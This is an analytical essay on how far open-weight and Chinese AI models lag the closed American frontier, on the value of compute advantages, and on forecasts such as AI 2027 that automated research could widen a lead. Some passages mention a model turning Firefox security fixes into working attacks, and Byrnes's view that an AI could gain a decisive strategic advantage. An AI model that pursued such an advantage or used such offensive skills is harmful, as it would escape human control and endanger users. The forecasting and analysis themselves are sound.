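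In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the gap at 3.5 months, usually rounded to three, and 7 points. The increase to four months and 8 points is too small to show that the gap was widening. The earlier lag had a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch AI had calculated it differently, by averaging the time between the two groups' progress curves from 2023 onwards. The gap also varied a lot within that period, and it closed for a while in the summer of 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B counted as level with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

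Another analysis from 2026 used 9 public tests, whose questions anyone can download, and 8 tests that were at least partly private. For each test, it set a series of scores, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model reached each score the first open-weight model did. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview was the first closed model to reach several of the scores, and DeepSeek's R1 became the first open-weight model to reach them 4.3 months later. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. On both kinds, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

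By October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, included a separate figure for hacking and other computer-security skills. It put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. A model that far behind can still do harm. Later that month Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each.

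### American and Chinese models

The South China Morning Post article *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that some experts thought the United States was at least three years ahead of China in AI when ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Estimates of the lead in 2026 range from a few weeks to nine months.

In the spring, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave an estimate near the top of that range. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, in computer security, programming, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI put the model about eight months behind the leading American ones but considered it the most capable Chinese model so far. In June David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine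 months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and Artificial Analysis soon ranked it third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Chow wrote that after Kimi K3 and a new model from Alibaba, which owns the South China Morning Post, the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. But the ranking doesn't show how many months earlier an American model had reached the same level. ABC News reported that Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth by mid-September.

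That summer, government testers also found Chinese models further behind in computer security than Kimi K3's ranking might suggest. CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, was probably the best open-weight model in this field when it came out, but still well below the strongest closed American models. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind. AISI's internal tests of earlier open-weight models had shown a gap of six to ten months, so by its estimates the gap had narrowed somewhat.

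Several much-quoted figures give the gap between the US and China as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research company, put the average gap at 10% to 15% over the year to mid-2026, with 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). After DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, the figure fell to about 3%, the lowest on record, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index found a gap of 39 Arena points, or 2.7%, in March, down from more than 300 points in May 2023.

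The percentage gap between Arena scores means very little, but the gap in points is informative. A model with a 39-point lead wins about 56% of votes, down from about 85% with a 300-point lead. The 39 points equal 2.7% only because scores are around 1,450. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model's score, the predicted results would stay the same, but the percentage gap would rise to nearly 9%.

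| Measure, 2026 | Gap in points | Gap in percent |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, March | 39 | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, after September | not given | about 3% |
| Artificial Analysis, 27 October | 12 | 21% |
| Artificial Analysis, 8 December | 18 | 28% |

A reader could conclude from one row that China had drawn level and from another that it was falling badly behind. On 8 December no Chinese model was in the Artificial Analysis top ten, and the highest-ranked, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47 points. 虎嗅网 added that Chinese models had largely lost their price advantage. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08.

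The nine-month figure appeared again in late November, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and the crackdown on distillation might leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. This is a projection rather than a measurement, and it is no longer than the gap Sacks had given in June and not much longer than the eight months CAISI gave for V4 Pro. There is some evidence that delays were getting longer. The Business Times reported that an American rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, which took effect on 19 November, could push the release of Z.ai's already late GLM-5.5 to the first quarter of 2027 or beyond.

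### Why the estimates differ

Training for public tests raises a model's scores more than its ability, and companies behind the frontier seem to do more of it. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers may try harder to score well on public tests, and CAISI found that V4 Pro did worse on CAISI's private tests than in DeepSeek's own report. This extra training is the most likely reason the lag is nearly twice as long on private tests as on public ones.

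But private tests can exaggerate the gap. To keep the questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes run them badly, instead of the developer's own service. Some supposedly private tests have also leaked to closed developers. OpenAI, for example, had access to part of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The true lag in general ability probably lies between the public and private figures, perhaps nearer the private ones, since developers also train for the kinds of question that private tests contain.

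Leakage also helps to explain the Artificial Analysis figures. The October revision that widened the gap from 3 points to 12 gave 60% of the weight to questions that are not public. By 8 December the best American score had risen by 7 more points and the best Chinese score by 1. The gap therefore grew by 15 points that autumn, 9 from the new tests and 6 from new models. If the new tests are better, the 9 points correct an earlier underestimate of the gap, while the other 6 show that the best Chinese score fell further behind.

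The measured gap also depends on the task, even within one field. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on short security tasks, but matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November, on attacks that took many steps through a simulated network. These two results give the range of four to seven months. The revised Artificial Analysis index gives 55% of its weight to long tasks of this general kind, which a model must work through by itself. Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs. Chinese models come closest in people's votes on single answers and tend to be further behind on long or unfamiliar work. Performance on such work is probably a better guide to who could automate research first.

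A lag in months can be measured only after a follower catches up, so the averages omit the newest and perhaps largest advances. In April 2026, according to AISI, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever recorded. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and did not match them. AISI still put its lag at only four to seven months, because it compared GLM-5.2 with older models that GLM-5.2 did match. How long followers would need to reach the April level was still unknown.

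scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, tried to make Kimi K3's lag less dependent on individual releases. Besides an estimate of the gap at that moment, the author fitted a trend to past scores and used it for a second estimate. A trend smooths out lucky releases, but the result depends on the curve one chooses, and it hides any sudden change of pace. If Kimi K3 really was a leap for Chinese developers, this method would understate it. The author thought that unlikely, because the only one or two changes in the trend over about five years had come with new kinds of model, not larger ones.

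None of these lags measures how long a rival would take to catch up. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, point out that part of Chinese models' ability comes from the United States, for instance through distillation or smuggled chips, so their ability might grow more slowly if American developers slowed down.

Public scores can mislead when a developer holds a model back. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of the two models that had surprised AISI. Anthropic's best publicly available model with an ECI score that month was Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April. Google had already reached a score less than half a point higher on 19 February. Going by public scores alone, Anthropic was eight weeks behind the frontier in the same month that it showed government testers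 one of the most capable hacking models they had seen.

The other model was GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April. If it counts as a match for Mythos Preview in computer security, Anthropic's visible lead over its closest rival lasted about three weeks at most. Open-weight developers were much further behind. In mid-October, GLM-5.3 was as capable as closed models had been at some point between mid-March and mid-April, so six months after the April jump it was either still just short of that level or had barely reached it.

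Restricted access continued after the first Mythos model. In June the American government was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios. Fable 5 was on the public rankings by July. Anthropic may also have had Mythos Preview for some time before April, just as OpenAI had GPT-4 for seven months before releasing it. The lead in the laboratories' internal models could therefore have been longer or shorter than three weeks, or OpenAI could have been ahead.

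## 2022 to 2026: Whether more computing power keeps a leader ahead

Computing power has been growing so fast that even a large advantage in chips keeps a developer only a few months ahead. Chips still look like a safer basis for a lead than better methods, because a rival has to buy, house and power its own chips but can learn a good method from a single paper.

### What a tenfold advantage is worth

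Suppose a follower knows everything the leader knows but has a tenth of its chips. The follower's calendar lag is the time since the leader itself had a tenth of its present effective compute. If the leader's effective compute grows by the same factor every year, then

lag in years = ln(leader's advantage) / ln(yearly growth)

If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware does not improve, a tenfold advantage in computing power equals ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, years of progress. If hardware also grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and the same advantage equals about 11 months of progress.

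Fourfold growth in hardware each year is realistic. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about that fast in both 2024 and 2025, and expects OpenAI and Anthropic to keep up the pace in 2026. Improvement in methods is much harder to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term *software progress* for the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given ability, through either better algorithms or better data. Anson Ho, who wrote it, guesses that the figure is 10-fold a year and is 80% confident that it lies between 2-fold and 50-fold. The table repeats the calculation for that range, with hardware growing fourfold a year.

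| Software progress a year | Growth in effective compute | Value of a tenfold advantage | Value of each further doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8-fold | 13 months | 4 months |
| 3-fold | 12-fold | 11 months | 3.3 months |
| 10-fold | 40-fold | 7.5 months | 2.3 months |
| 50-fold | 200-fold | 5.2 months | 1.6 months |

Ho's best guess is that a leader that doubled its chips overnight would gain only about ten weeks. Kokotajlo's correction about ideas also applies to chips, because a fixed advantage gives a shorter lead when everybody speeds up.

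A follower may also benefit from a faster kind of progress, the yearly fall in the computation needed to match an existing model. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, estimates this fall at 60-fold by one method and 16-fold by another, and forecasts 20-fold for the following year. At 20-fold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips could match the leader's model after about nine months without buying more. A commenter on the post objected that the highest estimate depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had made up for poor methods with enormous amounts of computation, so later developers could easily match them with less. The objection weakens the 60-fold figure as a measure of progress at the frontier, but a follower still benefits when a leader has used more computation than necessary.

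### Who has the chips

The newest estimates of how much computing power each developer uses are for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) expresses each amount as the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, that would have the same total rated speed. The last column applies the 40-fold growth rate from the table above.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | OpenAI's advantage | Value of that advantage |
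|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.1-fold | 10 days |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 1.5-fold | 1.2 months |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 1.00 million | 1.8-fold | 1.8 months |
| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 million | 2.8-fold | 3.4 months |

These gaps are small enough for a good idea or a well-timed release to outweigh them. Anthropic had fewer chips than OpenAI or Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, but it held first place on the Artificial Analysis index for much of the following autumn. It may have caught up in chips by then, and the 2025 figures are uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo in which OpenAI told investors how much power Anthropic's data centres used. Reported spending suggests a bigger gap, since OpenAI paid $16.3 billion for computing in 2025 and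 Anthropic paid $6.8 billion. But even a 2.4-fold advantage would amount to a lead of less than three months.

The gap between countries is much larger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while Google owned about 25%. Epoch AI put the world total at roughly 20 million H100 equivalents, so the Chinese companies owned about a million, considerably fewer than OpenAI used. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world total, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. A White House report cited by Osmonbekov puts the United States' share at 74%.

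The Chinese share leaves out smuggled chips and computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024, which is a lot for one developer but too few to change the balance between the countries. Rented computers may matter more. Moonshot, for example, trains its models on them.

On Ho's best guess, the formula gives a lag of about seven and a half months if a Chinese developer has a tenth of an American leader's computing power, and 11 months if it has a thirtieth. The first estimate is well within the range of four to nine months that most tests found in 2026. That agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show that chips explain the lag, because distillation would shorten it, weaker methods would lengthen it, and the two effects could roughly cancel out.

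### The export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The original rules covered chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections that it could legally sell in China. In October 2023 the government tightened the limits to include the H800, and Nvidia designed a much slower chip, the H20. The government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and agreed to allow them again that summer.

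In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is more powerful than any of these chips. By April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export it, according to Epoch AI. Huawei had by then become China's main source of new AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speeds, after Nvidia's sales were interrupted. The rule that took effect in November 2026 addressed the advanced chips that Chinese companies use in foreign data centres.

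The policy has tightened and loosened, and Chinese companies could buy useful chips for part of the period. China's share of the world's computing power has still fallen. The controls probably contributed, but so did the very large amounts American companies were spending.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million bought

DeepSeek's V3, the model on which R1 was built, is often cited as proof that chips matter less than Americans had assumed. DeepSeek's technical report says the company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek later put the cost of the additional training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000.

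The $5.6 million covers one successful training run. DeepSeek said that it excluded earlier research and experiments, and the figure also leaves out salaries, data purchases, and the cost of serving the finished model. If V3 learned from an American model's answers, the figure also omits what that model's developer paid to train it. Epoch AI notes that researchers usually count only the computation used to train the new model in such cases, which makes distilled models look more efficient than they are.

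DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is not directly comparable to the billions that American developers spend. OpenAI's $6.8 billion computing bill for 2024, for example, covered everything the company did that year, including failed experiments and hundreds of millions of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The DeepSeek figure is good evidence that a follower can make a strong model on a couple of thousand restricted chips, but not that a company with only those chips could have found out how.

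### Experiments, data and customers

Most of the computing power a developer uses for research never goes into a finished model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power in 2025 about evenly between serving users and research, and that most of the research share in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many improvements that look good at small scale fail at large scale. Developers therefore need large experiments, and a developer with ten times the chips can test more ideas at a realistic size. It will sometimes discover a useful method that a rival with fewer chips could not have identified, even if the rival had enough chips to use it.

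Chips also let a developer make *synthetic data*, training material that an AI model writes. A developer can train a model too big to sell at a reasonable price and use it to teach a smaller one. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, a small language model kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training computation. A follower that distils a rival's model gets some of the same benefit, but only from models the rival chooses to sell, while the leader can use its best model before anyone else has access to it.

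Serving customers takes chips away from research. Suppose a leader has ten times as many chips as a follower but uses half of them for customers, while the follower uses a tenth of its chips that way. The leader then has 5.6 times as many chips for research, which is worth about five and a half months, instead of the seven and a half that a tenfold advantage would be worth.

But revenue from customers also pays for more chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. According to Epoch AI, it then agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent an entire SpaceX data centre, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of another. Anthropic had fewer chips than OpenAI, but its popular product allowed it to rent more, even from a direct competitor whose supply shrank as a result.

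In principle, this could let the leaders pull away. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they started from 20% and kept growing fourfold a year while the world's supply tripled each year, they would have about 80% within five years. During those years, a follower growing threefold a year would fall behind by only about one extra month each year, on Ho's best guess. After that, the leaders' growth would have to slow to the chip industry's rate. A slowdown would make an existing advantage last longer. If hardware stopped growing and software progress fell to threefold a year, the tenfold advantage would again amount to a lead of 2.1 years.

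### Whether better algorithms help poor developers as much as rich ones

Followers can easily copy a published algorithm, but they may gain less from it than the leader does. Ho and others estimated in 2024 that training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which improvements were responsible. They trained small Transformers, with up to 29 million parameters, and replaced newer components with older ones to see how much more computation a model needed to predict text equally well. Most of the newer components reduced the computation by less than half.

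Gundlach and colleagues then compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that developers had used for language before 2017. To reach a modest level of accuracy, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a Transformer. To reach a better level, it needed 29 times as much. The Transformer's advantage therefore grew with scale, and the researchers extended the trend to the amounts of computation that notable models used in 2023:

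| Source of the gain | Estimated saving at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to Transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else included | 2.6-fold |
| All together | 3,360-fold |

At small scale, the total gain was under 100-fold, even when the researchers allowed generously for improvements they had not tested. They concluded that rich developers had gained far more from algorithms than poor developers had.

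This would also change the value of a tenfold advantage in chips. If much of what looks like yearly software progress comes from using a 2017 design at larger scales, a follower that can't afford to scale up misses out on that progress. In the extreme case, where algorithms have stopped improving and all progress comes from scale, only the fourfold yearly growth in hardware counts, and a tenfold advantage is worth a 20-month lead. Followers have recently done much better than that, so the extreme case is unlikely to be true of AI as a whole.

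The estimate also rests on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the experiments used no more than about 10¹⁸ calculations, and fewer than 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, while the conclusions concern models trained with up to 100,000 times as many. The researchers did not experiment with better data, and their study did not cover reasoning models. But their central finding has some independent support. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that improvements it classed as dependent on scale did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse, while others helped at every size tested. All the scale-dependent improvements in that study changed the attention mechanism. A follower with few chips might try such an idea on a small model, see no benefit, and drop it.

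*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, treats this kind of result as moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic research would not work without limits on computing power. Such a result would also be a reason for a government trying to preserve a lead to guard chips more closely than ideas.

Another experiment suggests that most of the gains came from data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text. They trained new models on combinations of the two and gave them all the same ten fairly easy tests. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was worth as much as a 12-fold increase in computation, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025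 recipe was worth a 3.7-fold increase. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 text came from much more of the web, with a trained filter to pick out useful pages.

Together the two changes cut the computing needed about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, much less than the 44-fold expected from multiplying their separate savings. Gundlach and colleagues had found the same pattern with algorithms, where a set of improvements that should have cut computing 21.7-fold cut it 7.9-fold together. A developer therefore cannot multiply the published savings of the improvements it copies to get its total saving. If 1.57-fold a year were the true rate of software progress everywhere, a tenfold advantage in chips would equal 15 months of software progress.

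The estimate is probably too low for the frontier. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ calculations per model, about a 400,000th of what Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used for R1. They suspect that small models get an unusually large benefit from clean text because they have no room for anything else. They also think better designs mattered mainly because they let developers train enormous models without the process breaking down, which an experiment on small models cannot detect. And they did not study reinforcement learning, which they credit with many of the gains of the previous two years.

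Data also differs from algorithms in how easily followers can copy it. All the text in this experiment was public, so any follower could have used it. But OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions of dollars on unpublished data, including work by experts and practice tasks for reinforcement learning. A follower can recover part of this data's value through distillation but has to pay for the rest.

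Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, goes further in doubting that algorithms have improved rapidly. He thinks that, apart from the Transformer and the correction to the balance between model size and training text, improvements to the core algorithm have made training less than 10 times more efficient since 2018. He checked whether this was plausible using nanochat, a small model that performs about as well as OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat about $73, a roughly 600-fold difference. He roughly divides this into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better algorithms, 2.5-fold from fitting the program to the chips, and 8-fold from better data. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to fit his view, so the example shows only that his view is possible.

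### Byrnes's case for a small team with few chips

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that an undiscovered method may need hardly any chips, whereas every estimate so far has assumed that the important methods will go on needing many. He does not think language models will ever found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. People can do this with a brain whose basic design fits into a fairly small genome. From this, and from humans' closeness to chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky had stressed, Byrnes infers that the human cortex uses a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out.

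Byrnes guesses that an AI with such an algorithm could learn from scratch to human level on about one gaming graphics card. That would be less than a thousandth of the computation developers were using to train language models in 2022. He expects that once the method did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take another 0 to 30 person-years of work. The change might take up to two years or happen within a single training run, and it would not require the AI to improve itself. He concludes that some AI would almost unavoidably gain a decisive strategic advantage, probably before its developers had released it. He expects the method to arrive in 5 to 25 years, but says nobody knows.

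Byrnes's view restores two of Yudkowsky's old premises, a few deep insights and modest hardware, so Hanson's old objection that every competitor would have the hardware too also applies to it. Byrnes thinks that tens of thousands of groups would be able to train such an AI once the method was known. One group would stay ahead only if it kept the method secret or finished before the others could copy it. That is plausible if the change takes a few weeks, but much less so if it takes two years and the researchers have published their early results, as Byrnes expects them to.

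The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to *Foom & Doom 1* that a weaker, less efficient version of the method would come first. Someone with a huge data centre could make it useful while it still needed perhaps 1,000 times as much computation as a brain. He expected such a system to be automating large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. Developers might also combine the new method with language models, which would make the change more gradual. He argued that a simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress either. A 30-page guide could explain the essentials of modern language models, yet developers needed years to get them to their present level.

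Byrnes had already argued that a gradual change requires some obstacle that takes a long time to remove, and he couldn't see what it would be. Greenblatt answered that making the algorithm efficient would be slow work. In his 2026 post, Byrnes replied that if the core algorithm of language models has improved less than 10-fold since 2018, developers must get close to the best available efficiency quickly. He called this weak evidence, and it is, because he has to assume that a completely different kind of AI would develop in the same way.

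A more basic doubt about the hardware estimate concerns memory. A human brain has something like 100 trillion connections between its neurons. An AI that needed one byte of memory for each would need thousands of times as much memory as a gaming card has. Nobody knows whether an AI would need anywhere near that much, so this does not refute Byrnes, but his figure is also a guess about an algorithm that nobody has seen.

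Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had remained unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, to explain why a powerful method could go undiscovered for so long. In November 2026 researchers proved it with the help of AI. The proof supports his point that people can take a long time to find an important result. It also weakens his 2025 view that existing AI will be only an ordinary research tool in the search for his missing algorithm. If AI does much of the searching, the developers with the most chips can run the most searches, and they may well find the method before a small team does.

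## 2024 to 2026: Forecasts that automated research will widen the gap

In 2026 AI systems took over a substantial share of the work of improving AI, and according to several forecasts this will widen the gap between developers again. In these forecasts, the leader needs to be only a few months ahead, provided that progress speeds up in the right way.

### Two projects, four months apart

Suppose two projects have matching staff, chips and plans and share nothing with each other, but one started four months earlier. The follower always has the ability the leader had four months before. The lag stays at four months, but the size of the leader's advantage depends on how ability grows.

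If ability grows exponentially, the leader stays ahead by the same ratio. If ability doubles every 9.6 months, for example, the leader is always 1.33 times as capable as the follower.

AI that speeds up its own improvement could grow faster than exponentially. A simple curve of this kind is

ability = 1 / (T − t)

where t is the date and T is the date on which the formula reaches infinity. The follower gets there four months later, so the leader's ability divided by the follower's is

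ratio = 1 + 4 / (months left until T)

This gives 1.33 with 12 months left, 2 with 4 months left, and 5 with 1 month left. An observer comparing the projects a year before T would notice nothing unusual, because the gap would look the same as the one between the two projects that grow exponentially.

In practice, followers learn from leaders. Suppose that each month the follower learns enough from the leader to close a tenth of the remaining gap in ability, on top of the progress from its own research.

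| Months before T | Exponential, nothing leaks | Exponential, with leakage | 1/(T − t), nothing leaks | 1/(T − t), with leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 2 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.09 | 5 | 1.9 |

Under exponential growth, leakage gradually erodes the lead. On the faster curve, leakage cuts the lag from 4 months to 1.4 and then to 0.9, and the leader barely gains for most of the year. But growth in the final stretch is too fast for the follower to keep up. Three days before T, the leader is nearly 8 times as capable as the follower, compared with 41 times if nothing leaks.

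This result assumes that ideas leak at the same monthly rate while research speeds up, much as Kokotajlo assumed in 2019. That would be realistic if ideas leaked only through gossip and people changing jobs. But the follower's AI systems could also read papers and test copied ideas, and those systems would get faster too. If the leakage rate in this example rose in proportion to the leader's ability, the ratio would shrink towards 1 even on the faster curve.

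Real growth also has limits. If both projects reach the same limit, the follower gets there four months after the leader and the gap closes. Such a lead is decisive only if the leader can use those months to do something its rival cannot undo.

### Leads that grow through research

The best-known forecast of a widening gap is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds its AI mainly to do AI research. It assumes that other companies are 3 to 9 months behind OpenBrain in late 2025. In mid-2026, a Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind. The central number is a multiplier for how much AI speeds up research on better methods. At 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

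| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026 | 1.5 | Six months behind |
| January 2027 | 3 | Steals OpenBrain's best model in February |
| March 2027 | 4 | Working on the stolen model |
| June 2027 | 10 | Working on the stolen model |
| August 2027 | 25 | Two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 |
| September 2027 | 50 | Two months behind |

Computing power accounts for about half of normal AI progress and grows at its normal speed whatever the multiplier. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes AI as a whole improve about 5 times as fast.

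DeepCent's lag falls from six months to two, but its disadvantage grows when measured in ordinary research. Six months at a multiplier of 1.5 equal nine months of ordinary research, while two months during which the multiplier climbs from 10 to 25 equal between 20 and 50. The two-project model shows the same pattern, but here the theft is a large, sudden leak and the projects are not identical. DeepCent works at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has 10% of the world's computing power and OpenBrain has 20%.

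The scenario's least accurate part so far is the size of the initial lead. Its leading company, OpenBrain, is a stand-in for whichever company is ahead, and its American competitors do not approach its January 2027 model until July. In reality, first place kept changing hands in the autumn of 2026. One of the scenario's authors later accepted in an online discussion that the race was closer than expected, but still thought that one company would probably be a couple of months ahead within a few years. The author argued that the race was close partly because OpenAI had stumbled, and that this would not last. A lead of a couple of months would be enough for automated research to widen the gap as the scenario describes, if the leader kept its work secret.

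*AI 2027*'s authors have revised their dates more than once. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75% in July.

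The biggest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. All of them now expect that a company will probably have a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI good enough that the company would rather have only automated researchers than only the best human ones.

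These revisions concern speed and, apart from the risk of theft, have little bearing on who will be ahead. Lifland and his colleagues, who did most to popularise the idea of a widening lead, think that if an American company trains such a system soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and perhaps the model too, which would cut the lead most when it mattered most.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) of Forethought make a more general argument for a sudden acceleration. They observe that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and estimate that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as human thinking. The computation used in the largest training runs rises about 4.5-fold a year, better training methods make it 3 times as effective each year, and improvements after the main training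 add another factor of 3. Together, these gains are equivalent to multiplying training computation more than 30-fold a year.

If AI's research output grows 25-fold a year, its contribution looks negligible until shortly before it dominates. AI that does 1% as much research as people do would do a quarter as much a year later and more than six times as much the year after that. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that once AI matches human researchers, a century of technological progress could happen in less than ten years.

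Automated research would speed up everyone who has the AI, so it does not by itself favour the leader. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone, in which AI improves AI without waiting for new chips, would favour the leader because a single company could go through it on the computers it already has. Whether the process feeds on itself depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

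Suppose the first doubling of software ability takes 4 months, and each doubling gives the project twice as much research capacity. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the doublings take 4 months, 3 months, 2.25 months and so on, and an endless series of them would take 16 months in total. If each needs twice as much research as the last, every doubling takes 4 months and growth is exponential. If each needs 3 times as much, the doublings take 4, 6 and 9 months, and progress slows.

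Two isolated projects with a fixed lag would move apart in the first case, keep the same ratio in the second and draw together in the third. The curve 1/(T − t) is more extreme than all three because it assumes that doublings never get harder. Tom Davidson, a Forethought researcher, has a simple model of the first case. According to Lifland and colleagues, it predicts superintelligence in about a year if software alone can sustain the process.

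### Leads that grow through customers and chips

A lead could also compound without AI doing any research. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, models two economies, one of which starts ahead in AI. Customers' use of the leader's model may generate data that improves the model, which attracts more use. Or the leader may reinvest its higher income in chips, which let it train better models, serve more people and earn still more. Sytsma calls an advantage *decisive* when such feedback widens the gap until the follower can no longer compete.

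In the model, two things counter this feedback: technology spreads to the follower, and expanding quickly is difficult. To use invented numbers, if feedback adds 40% to the gap each year and copying removes 30%, the gap grows by 10% a year. If those figures are swapped, it shrinks by 10% a year. Fairly similar economies can therefore have opposite outcomes, with the leader pulling further ahead in one and the follower catching up in the other.

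Nobody knows how strong these forces are, so Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 combinations of strengths. In a companion post, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, he reports how many runs ended with the leader's income at least 100 times the follower's and the gap still growing.

| Result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Runs that reached a 100-fold income gap | 40% to 60%, depending on the assumptions |
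| Share of those in which better AI sped up AI progress | 96% |
| Runs that got there through customers and chips alone | 82 of 4,000 |
| Median time with self-improving AI | about 10 years, and as little as 3 |
| Median time without it | about 14.5 years |

In the model, a lead became overwhelming without self-improving AI in 82 runs, about 2% of the total. Nearly all of the 82 depended on chips. The loop from customers to data and back hardly ever produced such a lead by itself.

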